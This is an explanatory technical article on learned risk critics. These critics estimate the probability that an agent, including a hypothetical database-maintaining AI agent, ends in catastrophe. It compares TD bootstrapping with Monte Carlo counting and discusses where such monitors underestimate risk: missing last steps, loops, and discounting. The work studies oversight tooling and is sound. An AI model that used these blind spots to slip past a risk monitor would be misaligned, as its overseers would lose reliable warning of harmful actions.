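# Bootstrapped estimates of catastrophe probability and how they go wrong

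## What a risk critic estimates and how it learns

A risk critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an agent is to end in some harmful outcome, given its current situation. For example, it might estimate the probability that a self-driving car will crash, or that a language model carrying out tasks on a computer will lose a company's records. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions. In that field, "critic" usually means a function that scores situations by what tends to follow from them. Researchers often call a risk critic a "safety critic", as in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), where it estimates the probability of future failure for a state and an action.

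Running an agent many times and counting disasters works badly for the disasters that matter most, because they are rare and each one counted has already done its damage. Rare disasters still matter because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures when more than a billion users run agents at once. A count also describes the agent in general, while an overseer, whether a person or a program, needs an estimate for the current moment in a run. If the agent has taken twenty steps and proposes another, the overseer needs to know the probability that the run will end in disaster if the agent takes that step.

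### The failure probability and its equation

Stating that question exactly requires a few terms, most of which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines in the standard way. A state describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state, possibly at random. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it may also be random. An episode is one run from beginning to end. Failure is the harmful outcome in question, modelled as an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and which ends the episode. An episode that ends in any other state has ended safely.

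The failure probability u(s) is then the chance that an agent in state s, following a given policy, ever reaches failure. Sometimes u(s) is defined over a limited horizon, as the chance of failing within the next fifty steps, for example. The probability depends on both the state and the policy. A cautious driver and a reckless one entering the same icy bend at the same speed have different failure probabilities.

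Looking one step ahead gives an equation for u. Suppose the agent is in s and has not yet failed. To fail eventually, it must move to some next state s′ and then fail from there, and the chance of failing from s′ is u(s′). Weighting each s′ by the probability P(s′ | s) that the agent moves to it under its policy gives

u(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · u(s′), summed over all next states s′,

with u = 1 at failure and u = 0 at a safe end. This is the Bellman equation for the failure probability: away from the end states, u is the average of u over the successors. A function that satisfies it everywhere is a fixed point, because putting the function into the right-hand side gives the same function back.

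The derivation assumes that the state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. For a language-model agent, the state therefore has to include the transcript so far, or a summary that keeps everything relevant, and not just the latest command.

Textbooks usually write the Bellman equation for rewards, where the "value" of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The failure probability is a special case. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes it as the value function of an adversary who receives a reward of 1 for each failure. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, treat a car crash similarly. They follow the car until it leaves the set of all states in which it has not crashed, and fix the values at the exits. The theory of learning from rewards, including its known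 problems, therefore also applies to risk.

An overseer deciding whether to allow an action needs a version of the estimate that depends on that action. This version, u(s, a), is the chance of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Its equation has the same form, with the first action held fixed.

### Two ways to learn it, on one example

A hypothetical software agent looks after a company's database. It starts in a state called Routine, with read-only access. One time in a hundred it obtains permission to change live data, which puts it in a state called Elevated. Otherwise it finishes safely. From Elevated, one time in ten it starts a clean-up script with no backup in place, which puts it in a state called Exposed. Otherwise it again finishes safely. From Exposed, the script destroys records one time in five, which counts as failure.

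Solving the Bellman equation backwards gives u(Exposed) = 0.2, u(Elevated) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and u(Routine) = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one episode in 5,000. In practice nobody knows the transition probabilities, so an estimate, written û, has to come from observed episodes.

The Monte Carlo estimate is the share of complete episodes from a state that end in failure. The count can start in the middle of things. *ProbGuard* (2026) takes a language model's half-written response as the state, has the model complete it many times, runs a judge on each full response, and uses the share of unsafe ones as the risk. One can also keep a Monte Carlo estimate up to date episode by episode:

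û(s) ← û(s) + α · (outcome − û(s)),

where the outcome is 1 for failure and 0 for a safe end, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. If α is one over the number of visits to s so far, û(s) is exactly the running average.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes one substitution. It does not wait for the outcome, and moves the estimate towards the estimate for the next state:

û(s) ← û(s) + α · (û(s′) − û(s)).

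*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave temporal-difference (TD) learning its first formal treatment, though programs had used versions of it since a checkers program of the 1950s. In Sutton's example, a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, then raises the estimate to 75% on Tuesday. A TD learner raises its estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then raises the estimate if it rained and lowers it if it didn't.

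The two rules can move the same estimate in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose the database agent goes from Routine to Elevated to Exposed and then, by luck, finishes safely. With α = 0.1 and the starting estimates below, TD raises the estimate for Elevated to 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.01) = 0.029, while Monte Carlo lowers it to 0.01 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.01) = 0.009.

| State | True u | Estimate before | After Monte Carlo update | After TD update |
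| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Elevated | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Exposed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Because the episode ended safely, the Monte Carlo rule lowers the risk estimate of every visited state that isn't already at zero. The TD rule raises the estimate for Elevated because the next state had a high estimate, and it does not use what happened afterwards. (The rules agree for Exposed, since the episode ends at the next step and the value of that end state is known.) The TD estimate of 0.029 is too high, but this episode was unusual. Nine in ten visits to Elevated end safely at once, and each of these lowers the estimate. With Exposed at 0.2, the increases and decreases balance on average when the estimate for Elevated is 0.02, which is the solution of the Bellman equation.

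Reinforcement learning researchers use "bootstrapping" to mean fitting one estimate to another in this way. This is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples a data set many times to gauge how uncertain an estimate is. Sutton wrote that bootstrapping might be what makes TD methods efficient, but that it can also make them "difficult to analyze and to have confidence in". For example, if the estimate for Exposed is wrong, the update for Elevated copies the mistake. Monte Carlo estimates avoid this problem because they don't depend on other estimates.

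Monte Carlo estimates do need finished episodes, though, which matters for oversight. If an overseer stops the agent in Exposed, the overseer will never learn how that episode would have ended, so there is no outcome to include in a Monte Carlo estimate. A TD learner can still use every transition up to the interruption.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a range of updates between these two rules, which follow the episode for n steps and then substitute an estimate for the rest. With n = 1 this is the TD rule above, and with n as long as the episode it is Monte Carlo.

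### Why counting needs about 1/u episodes

If each episode fails with probability u, the average wait for the first failure is 1/u episodes. For the database agent that is 5,000 episodes, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure in the first 5,000.

A usable estimate also requires seeing many more than one failure. The Monte Carlo estimate from N episodes has variance u(1 − u)/N. When u is tiny, the relative error, which is the error divided by the true probability, matters most. An error of 0.001 is small if the true probability is 0.2, but it is five times the true probability if that is 0.0002. Dividing the variance by u² gives a relative variance of (1 − u)/(uN), as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out, so the number of episodes needed for any fixed relative accuracy grows like 1/u. A typical error of 10% requires about 100/u episodes,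 or half a million for the database agent. Cheng and Weare call this scaling "fatal" when u is very small.

*Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) reports thirty independent Monte Carlo runs on a structure whose failure probability was about 0.000015. With 4,000 samples per run, twenty-nine of the thirty runs produced no failures and so estimated the probability as zero. The reported average of 0.033 failures per run implies that the remaining run had one failure. Its estimate would have been 1 in 4,000, roughly seventeen times too high. Every run produced at least one failure only at 256,000 samples, the largest number tried.

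Such an estimate is therefore either zero or much too large until the data contain several times 1/u episodes. Bootstrapping is meant to do better by learning each step toward failure separately, from episodes that mostly end well.

### From a table to a trained critic

A table can hold estimates for three states, but not for all the transcripts of a language-model agent, since hardly any two are alike. A practical risk critic therefore uses function approximation, in which a neural network, for example, computes the estimates for all states from one shared set of parameters. The critic can then produce an estimate for a state it was never trained on, but a correction made for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

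Training works on recorded transitions. *MESA* (2021) gives a typical loss, the squared difference between û(s, a) and the target

c + γ · (1 − c) · û(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next action (the loss averages over the possible ones) and c is 1 if s violates the safety constraint and 0 otherwise. At a failure the target is 1. Everywhere else it is the next estimate multiplied by γ. The same switch appears in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024), whose critic has only two values, safe and unsafe, so that the equation becomes a logical "or": a state is unsafe if it is a failure already or if it leads to one.

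The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the estimate once per step, so a failure k steps away counts for γ^k. In reward learning, it keeps the sum of rewards over an endless future finite. A probability cannot exceed 1, so it does not need discounting to stay finite, and Cheng and Weare set γ = 1. Critics that keep γ below 1 estimate something smaller than the failure probability.

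Training data are off-policy when they come from a different policy than the one whose risk is being estimated, such as an earlier version of the agent or a human operator. Off-policy data are often all that is available, because people don't want to run a new agent at length just to observe its failures. The critic's accuracy then depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the data include the states that can lead to failure. If careful human operators never ran the script without a backup, their logs contain no visits to Exposed, and the critic has to extrapolate its estimate for that state.

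A critic is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of failure, so about 1% of the cases it rates at 1% should fail. Its numbers can be taken literally only if it is calibrated, but calibration alone does not make it useful. A critic that gave every case the average failure rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell Exposed from Routine.

### Margins, single steps and the direction of errors

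A margin critic is similar to a risk critic, but it estimates how close the agent will come to failure, as a distance. For a car, this might be the smallest gap in metres between it and any obstacle over the rest of the drive. Bootstrapping can train a margin critic too, because the smallest gap from now on is the smaller of the present gap and the smallest gap from the next state on. A margin critic can learn from how close a near miss came, whereas the outcome of a near miss is just 0 for a risk critic. But a margin is not a probability, so an overseer can't compare it with a tolerance such as one failure in a million. A margin of forty centimetres is ample for a driver whose clearance never varies, but alarming for one whose clearance varies by half a metre.

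Many safety filters evaluate only the current step. *DreamGuard* (2026) distinguishes immediate risks, where the proposed action is itself hazardous, from long-horizon risks, where an action looks benign on its own but contributes to a hazardous outcome in combination with the accumulated context. The database agent's request for write permission is a long-horizon risk. A classifier that checks only the request itself for harm will let it pass, even though the failure probability has just risen a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.02.

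A critic can learn the risk of a long sequence of actions from a safety rating for single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule-based program that rates the safety of one action. It then uses TD learning to train a critic for whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. The critic's target is the one-step rating multiplied by the probability that the manoeuvre either ends there or is safe from the next state on. In one of the paper's two grid worlds, the agent has a 30% chance at every step of having to repeat its previous move, so braking right beside a pedestrian is too late. Agents with the manoeuvre critic committed considerably fewer violations during training than the comparison agents, including one with only the one-step filter. The rules were correct and the sensors were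 free of noise, which made the task easier than it would be in most real settings.

Their critic outputs the probability of safety, so its scale runs opposite to that of u. This is one reason "overestimation" is ambiguous in this literature. In reward learning, it means the learner is too optimistic, but a critic that estimates risk is too optimistic when its output is too low. It is clearer to say whether the estimated risk is too low, which lets dangerous actions through, or too high, which stops harmless work.

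## Why bootstrapping can work with few observed failures

A rare disaster can consist of steps that each happen fairly often. Suppose an agent reaches failure only by completing four steps in a row. It completes each step it attempts one time in ten, and the episode ends safely if it misses one. The probability of failure from the start is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Counting failures from the bottom takes about 100/u episodes, here a million, to bring the typical error down to 10%. The alternative is to estimate the four steps separately and multiply the results. Solving the Bellman equation is equivalent to this on this ladder. The estimate for the top rung is the share of tries at the last step that succeed. The estimate one rung down is the top rung's estimate times the share of tries at the third step that succeed, and so on to the bottom.

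An estimate of a probability of 0.1 from m tries has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × m) = 9/m. When errors are small, the relative variances of independent estimates add when the estimates are multiplied, so the four steps give 36/m. An error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which requires m = 3,600 tries at each step, or 14,400 transitions in all. The million Monte Carlo episodes contain about 1.1 million transitions, nearly eighty times as many. The gap widens with more steps. With six steps, u is one in a million, and Monte Carlo needs 100 million episodes, while the separate estimates need 32,400 transitions.

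The 14,400 transitions include about 360 failures, which is more than the hundred or so among the million episodes. The method therefore reduces the number of episodes needed but not the number of failures, which have to happen somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. The method also requires the ability to start episodes on every rung. For a software agent, this means restoring a test environment to a chosen state and letting the agent continue from there.

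If every episode starts at the bottom, the saving disappears completely. Say N₀ episodes start, N₁ of them complete the first step, N₂ the second, and so on. The product of the four estimated probabilities is

(N₁/N₀) × (N₂/N₁) × (N₃/N₂) × (N₄/N₃) = N₄/N₀,

which is the Monte Carlo estimate.

| Step | Tries, all starts at the bottom | Share of the variance | Tries, starts on every rung | Share of the variance |
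| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,600 | 25% |
| Second | 100,000 | 1% | 3,600 | 25% |
| Third | 10,000 | 9% | 3,600 | 25% |
| Last, into failure | 1,000 | 90% | 3,600 | 25% |

A million starts at the bottom give far more tries at the first step than anybody needs and only a thousand at the last, where nearly all of the error comes from. Starting on every rung moves the effort to where tries are scarce. (Splitting methods exploit the same fact without bootstrapping, by restarting simulations from intermediate states.)

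### Routes that merge

Episodes that began elsewhere can supply the missing tries without anyone arranging it. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain this with a website that shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a page. Some visitors to each version click through to the same checkout page, and a few of those buy something. Monte Carlo estimates each version's sales rate from that version's visitors only. TD multiplies the version's own click rate by the sales rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

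Suppose 10,000 people see each version, 10% of them click, and 1% of those who click buy, so each version produces about ten sales. The typical relative error is 32% for the Monte Carlo estimate and 4% for the TD estimate. Most of the TD error comes about equally from estimating the version's own click rate and the shared checkout rate.

Cheikhi and Russo prove a general formula for the gain. As the data grow, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's for a state s approaches a weighted average, over the states s′ that can follow s, of the share of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. A state s′ gets more weight if episodes from s visit it often and if the next step from it changes the expected outcome a lot. The ratio is about 0.019 for the website. It is exactly 1 for the ladder with all starts at the bottom, because every visit to a higher rung comes after a visit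 to the bottom. Extra starts and merging routes both help because they add visits to later states from episodes that did not pass through s.

TD's advantage is even larger when estimating the difference in value between two states. In one test, Cheikhi and Russo generated random processes with five states at each of about 120 stages, and ran TD and Monte Carlo on 2,000 episodes. TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's for the value of one starting state, but as little as a hundredth for the difference between two. Once the routes from both states reach a common state, both TD estimates use the same value for everything that follows, so any error in that value cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. An overseer who only has to pick the safer of two actions needs only the difference.

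This advantage depends on what counts as the same state. If the website's records distinguish "checkout after version 17" from "checkout after version 18", no routes merge and TD gives the same answers as Monte Carlo. If the records treat them as one state but version 17 attracts less serious buyers, TD is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Choosing states is difficult for language-model agents, because a table that treats each whole transcript as a state would have almost nothing to pool. A neural network can still pool by giving similar transcripts similar estimates, but this helps only if the transcripts it treats as similar carry similar risk.

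### A chain on which counting fails

A process on the ladder can only move up, but real processes drift back and forth, so each estimate depends on its neighbours in both directions. This makes it less obvious that bootstrapping keeps its advantage. Cheng and Weare answered this question for least-squares TD, which uses the observed share of moves from each state to each other state as the transition probabilities. It then solves the resulting Bellman equation exactly, instead of adjusting its estimates one transition at a time.

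Their test case is a chain of n states in a row, where each step either stays put or moves to a neighbouring state. The probabilities make the chain settle near one of the two ends or in the middle, with a ridge on either side of the middle that it seldom crosses. As n increases, the ridges get higher and the time to escape from the middle grows exponentially. But no single step is rare, because from every state between the two ends, the probability of moving to each neighbour is at least 0.13, whatever the value of n.

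If the right end is failure and the left end is a safe finish, the failure probability is the chance of reaching the right end first. Researchers who study rare transitions usually call it the committor. For episodes that start right next to the safe end, the exact formula gives about 0.008 at n = 20, 0.0002 at n = 40 and 0.0000003 at n = 80. At n = 80, Monte Carlo would need about 360 million complete episodes from that state to estimate the probability with a 10% error.

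Cheng and Weare ran least-squares TD on only single transitions, with starting states spread evenly over the chain. The relative variance of its estimates grew more slowly than n³, while Monte Carlo's grew exponentially. They used 10n³ transitions at each size, or about 5.1 million at n = 80. At that size, their variance formula gives a typical error of about 6% for the state next to the safe end. They also simulated the estimator 30,000 times, and the errors agreed well with the formula. The results were similar for the average time until the chain reaches either end.

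The result is surprising because the standard worst-case analysis of linear equations predicts large errors in just this situation. To see why that analysis is too pessimistic, take two states k and ℓ, and let Q be the probability of getting from k to ℓ by any route before returning to k or ending the episode. The failure probability at k is then at least Q times the failure probability at ℓ. So if ℓ is fairly easy to reach from k, the two probabilities can't differ by an enormous factor, and a small mistake about how often k leads to ℓ can only do limited damage to the estimate at k, relative to its size. The mistake itself is also small if the transition is rare, since the variance of an estimated share is roughly proportional to the share. The first theorem turns this into a bound. For the failure probability, and with single transitions as data, the relative variance times the number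 of transitions is at most the sum, over all pairs of different states, of

P(ℓ | k) / (μ(k) · Q²),

where μ(k) is the share of the data that starts in k.

The second theorem adds three assumptions, and under them the sum grows no faster than n³:

- Every state gets a fair share of the starts, at least α/n for some fixed α.
- Common steps connect the whole chain. From any state one can get to any other by steps that each have a probability of at least c, and c does not shrink as n grows.
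- Long jumps are very rare. The probability of jumping directly between two states that lie d common steps apart is at most a constant times e^(−βd²).

These conditions can be restrictive because the bound contains the factor e^((log c)²/β), which grows quickly as c falls. With β = 1, it is about 200 for c = 0.1 and about 1.6 billion for c = 0.01. This is only an upper bound, and the true error may be much smaller, but bootstrapping does have a real limit. It helps when a tiny probability is the product of moderate ones. If the only way to fail is a single step with a probability of one in a million, somebody still has to observe that step many times, which takes many millions of tries.

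The second assumption also excludes processes with irreversible steps, such as deleting a backup, which are the kind of steps a risk critic is meant to handle. But the ladder also violates this assumption, because the agent never climbs down, and separate estimates still work well on it. The conditions are sufficient for the saving but not necessary.

### Step length and starting states

A training example can span several steps, as in the n-step updates described earlier. Cheng and Weare call the number of steps the lag time. They tried different lags on a slower chain of 40 states, which moves a fifth as often, and the error was smallest at a lag of about 30. At very short lags the chain has usually not moved, so most examples carry little information, while very long lags lose the benefit of bootstrapping. A language-model agent that spends most of its steps reading files is a slow chain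 in this sense, so a critic for it would probably do better with targets several steps ahead.

The starting states matter more. When Cheng and Weare drew them from the chain's natural distribution (the share of time it spends in each state if left to run) instead of spreading them evenly, the errors grew exponentially with n, and at n = 80 the method usually produced no answer. Any given state on top of a ridge is drawn only about once or twice in five million draws, so some of these states are likely to be missing from the data, and the equations then have no unique solution.

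Logs of an agent's ordinary work are much closer to the natural distribution than to the even one. They contain many routine situations and very few situations between routine and disaster. So the cubic bound does not apply to a critic trained only on such logs, however many there are.

The theorems also apply only when a table stores one estimate per state and the equations are solved exactly. They don't cover function approximation, which every practical risk critic uses, or online TD, which adjusts the estimates one transition at a time. Cheng and Weare expect online TD to converge very slowly, even with a table, when the rare event takes a long time to occur.

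Later theory has made some progress on missing states. In *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage*, Mou and Qian (2024) still study the tabular case, but they let the data miss most of the states. They prove that TD does at least about as well as Monte Carlo once the data contain enough visits to the state in question, and that it improves as the data cover more of the states that episodes reach from there. On a grid of 10,000 states, 45 episodes touched only about 4% of them, yet TD was close to the best accuracy that theory allows for large samples, because a few hundred well-visited states accounted for 95% of the visits that followed. They also prove that in the worst case no method can obtain the full benefit of pooling while rare states remain unobserved.

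Mou and Qian's guarantee bounds absolute error, which is a weak standard for rare failures. Part of the bound shrinks like one over the number of episodes, however small the estimated quantity u is. The bound is therefore not useful for relative error until there are at least about 1/u episodes, and by then Monte Carlo samples are starting to include failures as well.

### Stratospheric warmings from short forecasts

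Meteorologists have used the same recursion on events too rare for the historical record. In winter, a ring of strong westerly wind circles the Arctic high in the stratosphere. In about six winters out of ten it collapses and the wind reverses, which can bring severe cold to the ground below. Mild reversals happen often enough to count, but there are too few extreme ones. Finkel (2021), in *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations*, tried to estimate their probability from short runs of a highly idealised model. Finkel, Gerber and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the statistics of extreme events hidden in short weather forecast data*, then used forecasts from a leading weather centre.

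The data covered 20 winters. The centre had produced two batches of forecasts a week, each with ten slightly different runs of 46 days. The forecast days that fall between November and February add up to about 2,700 winters, although runs from the same batch start out nearly identical and so provide less information than that total suggests. The season lasts 120 days, so no run covers all of it, and most runs stop before the outcome of their winter is clear.

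Finkel and colleagues used bootstrapping to address this problem. For each day of the season, they sorted the simulated weather into 150 groups by wind speed over the last five days, then counted how often each group led to each group on the next day. They then worked backwards from the end of February. A group already past the chosen wind threshold has a probability of 1, and any group still short of it at the end of the season has a probability of 0. Every other group gets the average probability of the groups it leads to on the following day, weighted by how often it leads to each.

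For mild events, which come every two or three years, the estimates agreed with the historical record and had much narrower error bars. For the most extreme events, the estimates were that once or twice in a thousand years the wind would reverse and blow at 40 metres per second, faster than its normal speed. Nobody has observed this, so the record can't confirm it. The estimates also describe the forecast model's climate, which may differ from the real one.

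A simpler calculation gave nearly the same rates. For each calendar day, the researchers took the share of all running forecasts that first crossed the threshold on that day, using the real weather for the days before each forecast began. They then added up the daily shares. Because this involves no bootstrapping, much of the gain evidently came from the large number of simulated winters. The recursion adds a probability for each state of the atmosphere along the way, which a risk critic has to produce and the simpler calculation can't provide.

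The definition of the states also mattered. A finer definition, with 200 groups and 15 days of wind speeds, scored slightly better on a test of 20-day predictions. But when Finkel and colleagues repeated the analysis with it on random halves of the years, the estimated rates differed systematically from those for all 20 years. They suspected overfitting and kept the coarser definition.

The method also has a limit that better grouping cannot remove. Each forecast starts close to weather that actually occurred and runs for 46 days, so the data never include states too extreme to reach in that time. Finkel and colleagues suggest launching new forecasts from the most extreme points of the old ones, so that they can reach more extreme states.

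### Patients, engines and trucks

Survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, has its own version of bootstrapping. In *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, Maystre and Russo (2022) trained a model that uses a patient's current measurements to predict the probability of the event at each future visit, given that it has not happened earlier. For the next visit, the training target is what happened. For each later visit, the target is the model's own prediction for that visit, made from the measurements at the next visit. They fitted the model to these targets, recomputed the targets and repeated.

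In a simulated example, each treatment had only ten patients, who became either healthy or sick after the first step and then faced a risk of 2% or 4% per step. As the number of treatments grew from ten to a thousand, the bootstrapped model ranked them more and more accurately, because it could use patients from all the treatments to learn what follows from being healthy or sick. The conventional method, which fits the model directly to the observed outcomes, did not improve.

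The gains on real records were smaller. Among 312 patients with a liver disease, bootstrapping gave better predictions than the conventional methods. Among 467 patients with HIV, it did about as well as a model that used only the first visit, probably because the records included just one changing measurement. On a synthetic data set, it matched the conventional method with about a quarter as many sequences. None of these events was rare, and at least 40% of each patient group had the event during the study. The results therefore support pooling but are weak evidence about tiny probabilities.

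Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024), in *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, applied the idea to neural networks. They took the targets from a copy of the network that changes more slowly, and compared the results with ordinary training on data about aircraft engines, trucks, listeners to a music service and simulated random walks. For each data set they scored predictions made at several points in time and over several horizons, 68 comparisons in all. Bootstrapping with the slow copy was best in 61 of them with a fairly simple network, but in only 42 with a more elaborate one, where ordinary training was best in 24.

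The truck data come closest to a rare failure, with 475 repairs of one component among 5,000 vehicles. Bootstrapping did better in all 18 comparisons with the simple network and worse in 15 of 18 with the elaborate one, though only five of those 15 differences were statistically clear. Across both networks, bootstrapping without the slow copy was best in just 4 of the 136 comparisons. So bootstrapping does help with neural networks, but not reliably, and the benefit depends on how one computes the targets. *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data* (Fah, Greiner and Dixon, 2026) adapts the method to patients whose visits come at irregular intervals.

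### The last step into failure

In each of these examples, the data contain the event being predicted. The website has sales, the forecasts include collapses of the polar wind, and the patient records include deaths. Bootstrapping passes information about failure backwards from the states next to it, so the data must contain some information about failure at those states.

Suppose an overseer has 3,600 tries at each of the first three steps of the ladder but has never let the agent attempt the fourth. If the calculation counts the fourth step as impossible because it is absent from the data, the estimate for the top rung is zero. The estimate for the rung below is 0.1 times zero, and so every lower estimate is also zero, however good the data on the lower steps. A missing step in the middle has the same effect. If there are several routes to failure and the data lack one of them, the estimated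 risk is positive but too low, which is harder to notice.

A neural network seldom outputs exactly zero for a state it has not seen. But the bootstrapping equation uses this extrapolated number to compute the estimates that depend on it, as if it were a measurement.

Trying the last step is much better than not trying it, even if no failure occurs. If 1,000 tries from the top rung produce no failures, the probability of the last step is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. The agent reaches the top rung in one episode out of a thousand, so the failure probability from the bottom is below about three in a million. Monte Carlo would need a million episodes without a failure to support the same bound. However, the estimate itself would still be zero, so the upper bound has to be reported instead, and ordinary TD training produces only the estimate.

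One way to supply the last step is to observe it, if the failure is tolerable or happens in a sandbox. The database agent described earlier destroys records in one out of five runs of the clean-up script without a backup, so 400 runs on copies of the database would estimate that probability to within about 10% and would ruin about 80 of the copies. Another way is to simulate the step, as the weather centre's model did, though the estimate is then only as accurate as the simulation.

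One can instead specify it, either by counting any run of the script without a backup as failure or by using an expert's estimate of the probability. The first choice changes the question from how often the agent destroys records to how often it risks doing so, which may be what the overseer wants to prevent anyway. The second keeps the original question, but any error in the expert's estimate affects every result. If the expert says 0.2 and the truth is 0.02, the estimated risk is ten times too high all the way down to Routine.

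## When the equation has a wrong solution or is not solved to the end

A bootstrapped estimate can be wrong even if every transition probability is known exactly. The Bellman equation may have several solutions, only one of which is the failure probability, and the program solving it may stop long before it gets close to the right one.

### Loops that satisfy the equation with any number

Suppose a software agent finishes its work and then waits for instructions that never come. It alternates forever between two states, Check (it looks at its inbox) and Sleep. It will never fail, so u is 0 in both. But the Bellman equation for these states is only

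u(Check) = u(Sleep) and u(Sleep) = u(Check),

which holds for 0, for 0.3 and for any other constant. The same is true of every set of states that the agent never leaves, and the states leading into the set inherit the number. If an agent ends up in this loop nine times in ten and otherwise fails, its true failure probability is 0.1. A critic that assigns 0.3 to the loop will assign 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to the start, and it will satisfy the equation everywhere.

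If all values lie between 0 and 1, a wrong solution can only overestimate the risk. Starting from an estimate of 0 everywhere except at failure, applying the equation k times to all states gives the chance of failing within k steps. As k grows, this estimate rises towards u and never exceeds any other solution, so u is the smallest solution. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, use this fact to justify the standard procedure, value iteration, which starts from zero and therefore approaches the right solution. But a neural network starts from arbitrary outputs, and in a closed loop no transition in the data will correct them.

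Loops cause more trouble when the equation is for the worst case, the failure probability under the most dangerous choice of actions. The equation can then have wrong solutions just because the agent could stay in a loop. In a five-state example from Hartmanns and Kaminski, two states lead to each other but also have a way out. The true worst-case probability at the start is 0.5, but any larger probability there also solves the equation.

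With a complete model of the system, one can search its graph for states that can't lead to failure and set their failure probability to 0. To compute the worst-case probability, one also merges each loop into a single state. A learned critic has no such graph to search, and when states are continuous, the number of solutions can be very large. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that for linear systems with n state dimensions, the Bellman equation for optimal control has at least "2n choose n" solutions, which is 6 for two dimensions and 184,756 for ten.

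### A critic with only two values

Castellano and colleagues, in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, worked out what the wrong solutions look like for a critic that only outputs safe or unsafe. They assume each action has only one possible result. The correct critic b(s, a) is 0 if the agent can avoid failure forever after taking action a in state s, and 1 if it can't. Its equation sets b(s, a) to 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise to the smallest b(s′, a′) among the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

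Convergence proofs in reinforcement learning usually require a contraction, which is an update that brings any two candidate functions closer together. This update isn't one, and it has many fixed points. The paper's main theorem describes them. One fixed point rates every action in every state as unsafe. For any other, take the set of states in which it rates at least one action as safe:

- An agent that starts in this set and avoids the actions rated unsafe stays in the set forever and never fails.
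- No state outside the set can lead into it.

So a critic that solves this equation exactly never classifies a doomed state as safe. It may classify safe states as unsafe, in the extreme case all of them. That extreme solution persists during training because each state's label comes from the critic's own output for the next state. If the critic rates every next state as unsafe, every new label is "unsafe" too.

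Castellano and colleagues prevent this collapse with states and actions that they know to be safe, for example from a trusted controller. Their algorithm trains a network on these examples and runs episodes that choose at random among the actions the network rates as safe. It then labels the recorded transitions using the equation, and retrains until the network agrees with every label that it implies. The known-safe examples keep the label 0 throughout. (In the database example, the safe ends of episodes do the same job.)

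Their test was a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques and known-safe examples from a small grid near the upright position. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps, and training was repeated with five random seeds. They compared the binary critic with a margin critic that had a discount factor of 0.9999. The binary critic led to significantly fewer failures during training. After training, choosing at random among the actions it rated as safe kept practically every episode safe. The margin critic matched this only when it rejected all actions with a predicted margin below a fairly large threshold, which left the agent with fewer choices.

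A pendulum is a very small, fully predictable system. The approach also doesn't carry over easily to agents that act at random, because b is 1 whenever unavoidable failure has any positive probability. For a language-model agent, that could be true of nearly every state, so classifying everything as unsafe might be correct but useless.

### Discounting and its price

The usual fix is a discount factor γ below 1. The equations for the waiting agent become u(Check) = γ · u(Sleep) and u(Sleep) = γ · u(Check), which hold only when both values are 0. In general, each update multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate solutions by at most γ. The update is therefore a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution and repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

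But the solution is now the probability that the agent fails before a random clock stops the episode, rather than the failure probability itself. The clock has a chance of 1 − γ of going off at each step. It corresponds to nothing in the world, and it always makes the estimated risk too low. The table gives the discounted value of a failure that is certain to happen.

| Steps until certain failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
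| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Discounting can also reverse the order of two risks. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a 20% chance of failing five steps from now gets a value of 0.19, while an agent certain to fail in 200 steps gets only 0.13. An overseer comparing these values would stop the wrong agent. No single correction factor can fix this, because the distortion depends on when the failure happens, which can't be determined from the critic's output.

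Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the distortion but slows the calculation. At the guaranteed rate, the error falls to a hundredth of its initial size in about 460 rounds when γ = 0.99, and in about 46,000 when γ = 0.9999. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) write in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that discounting "makes little sense" for probabilities of reaching a state.

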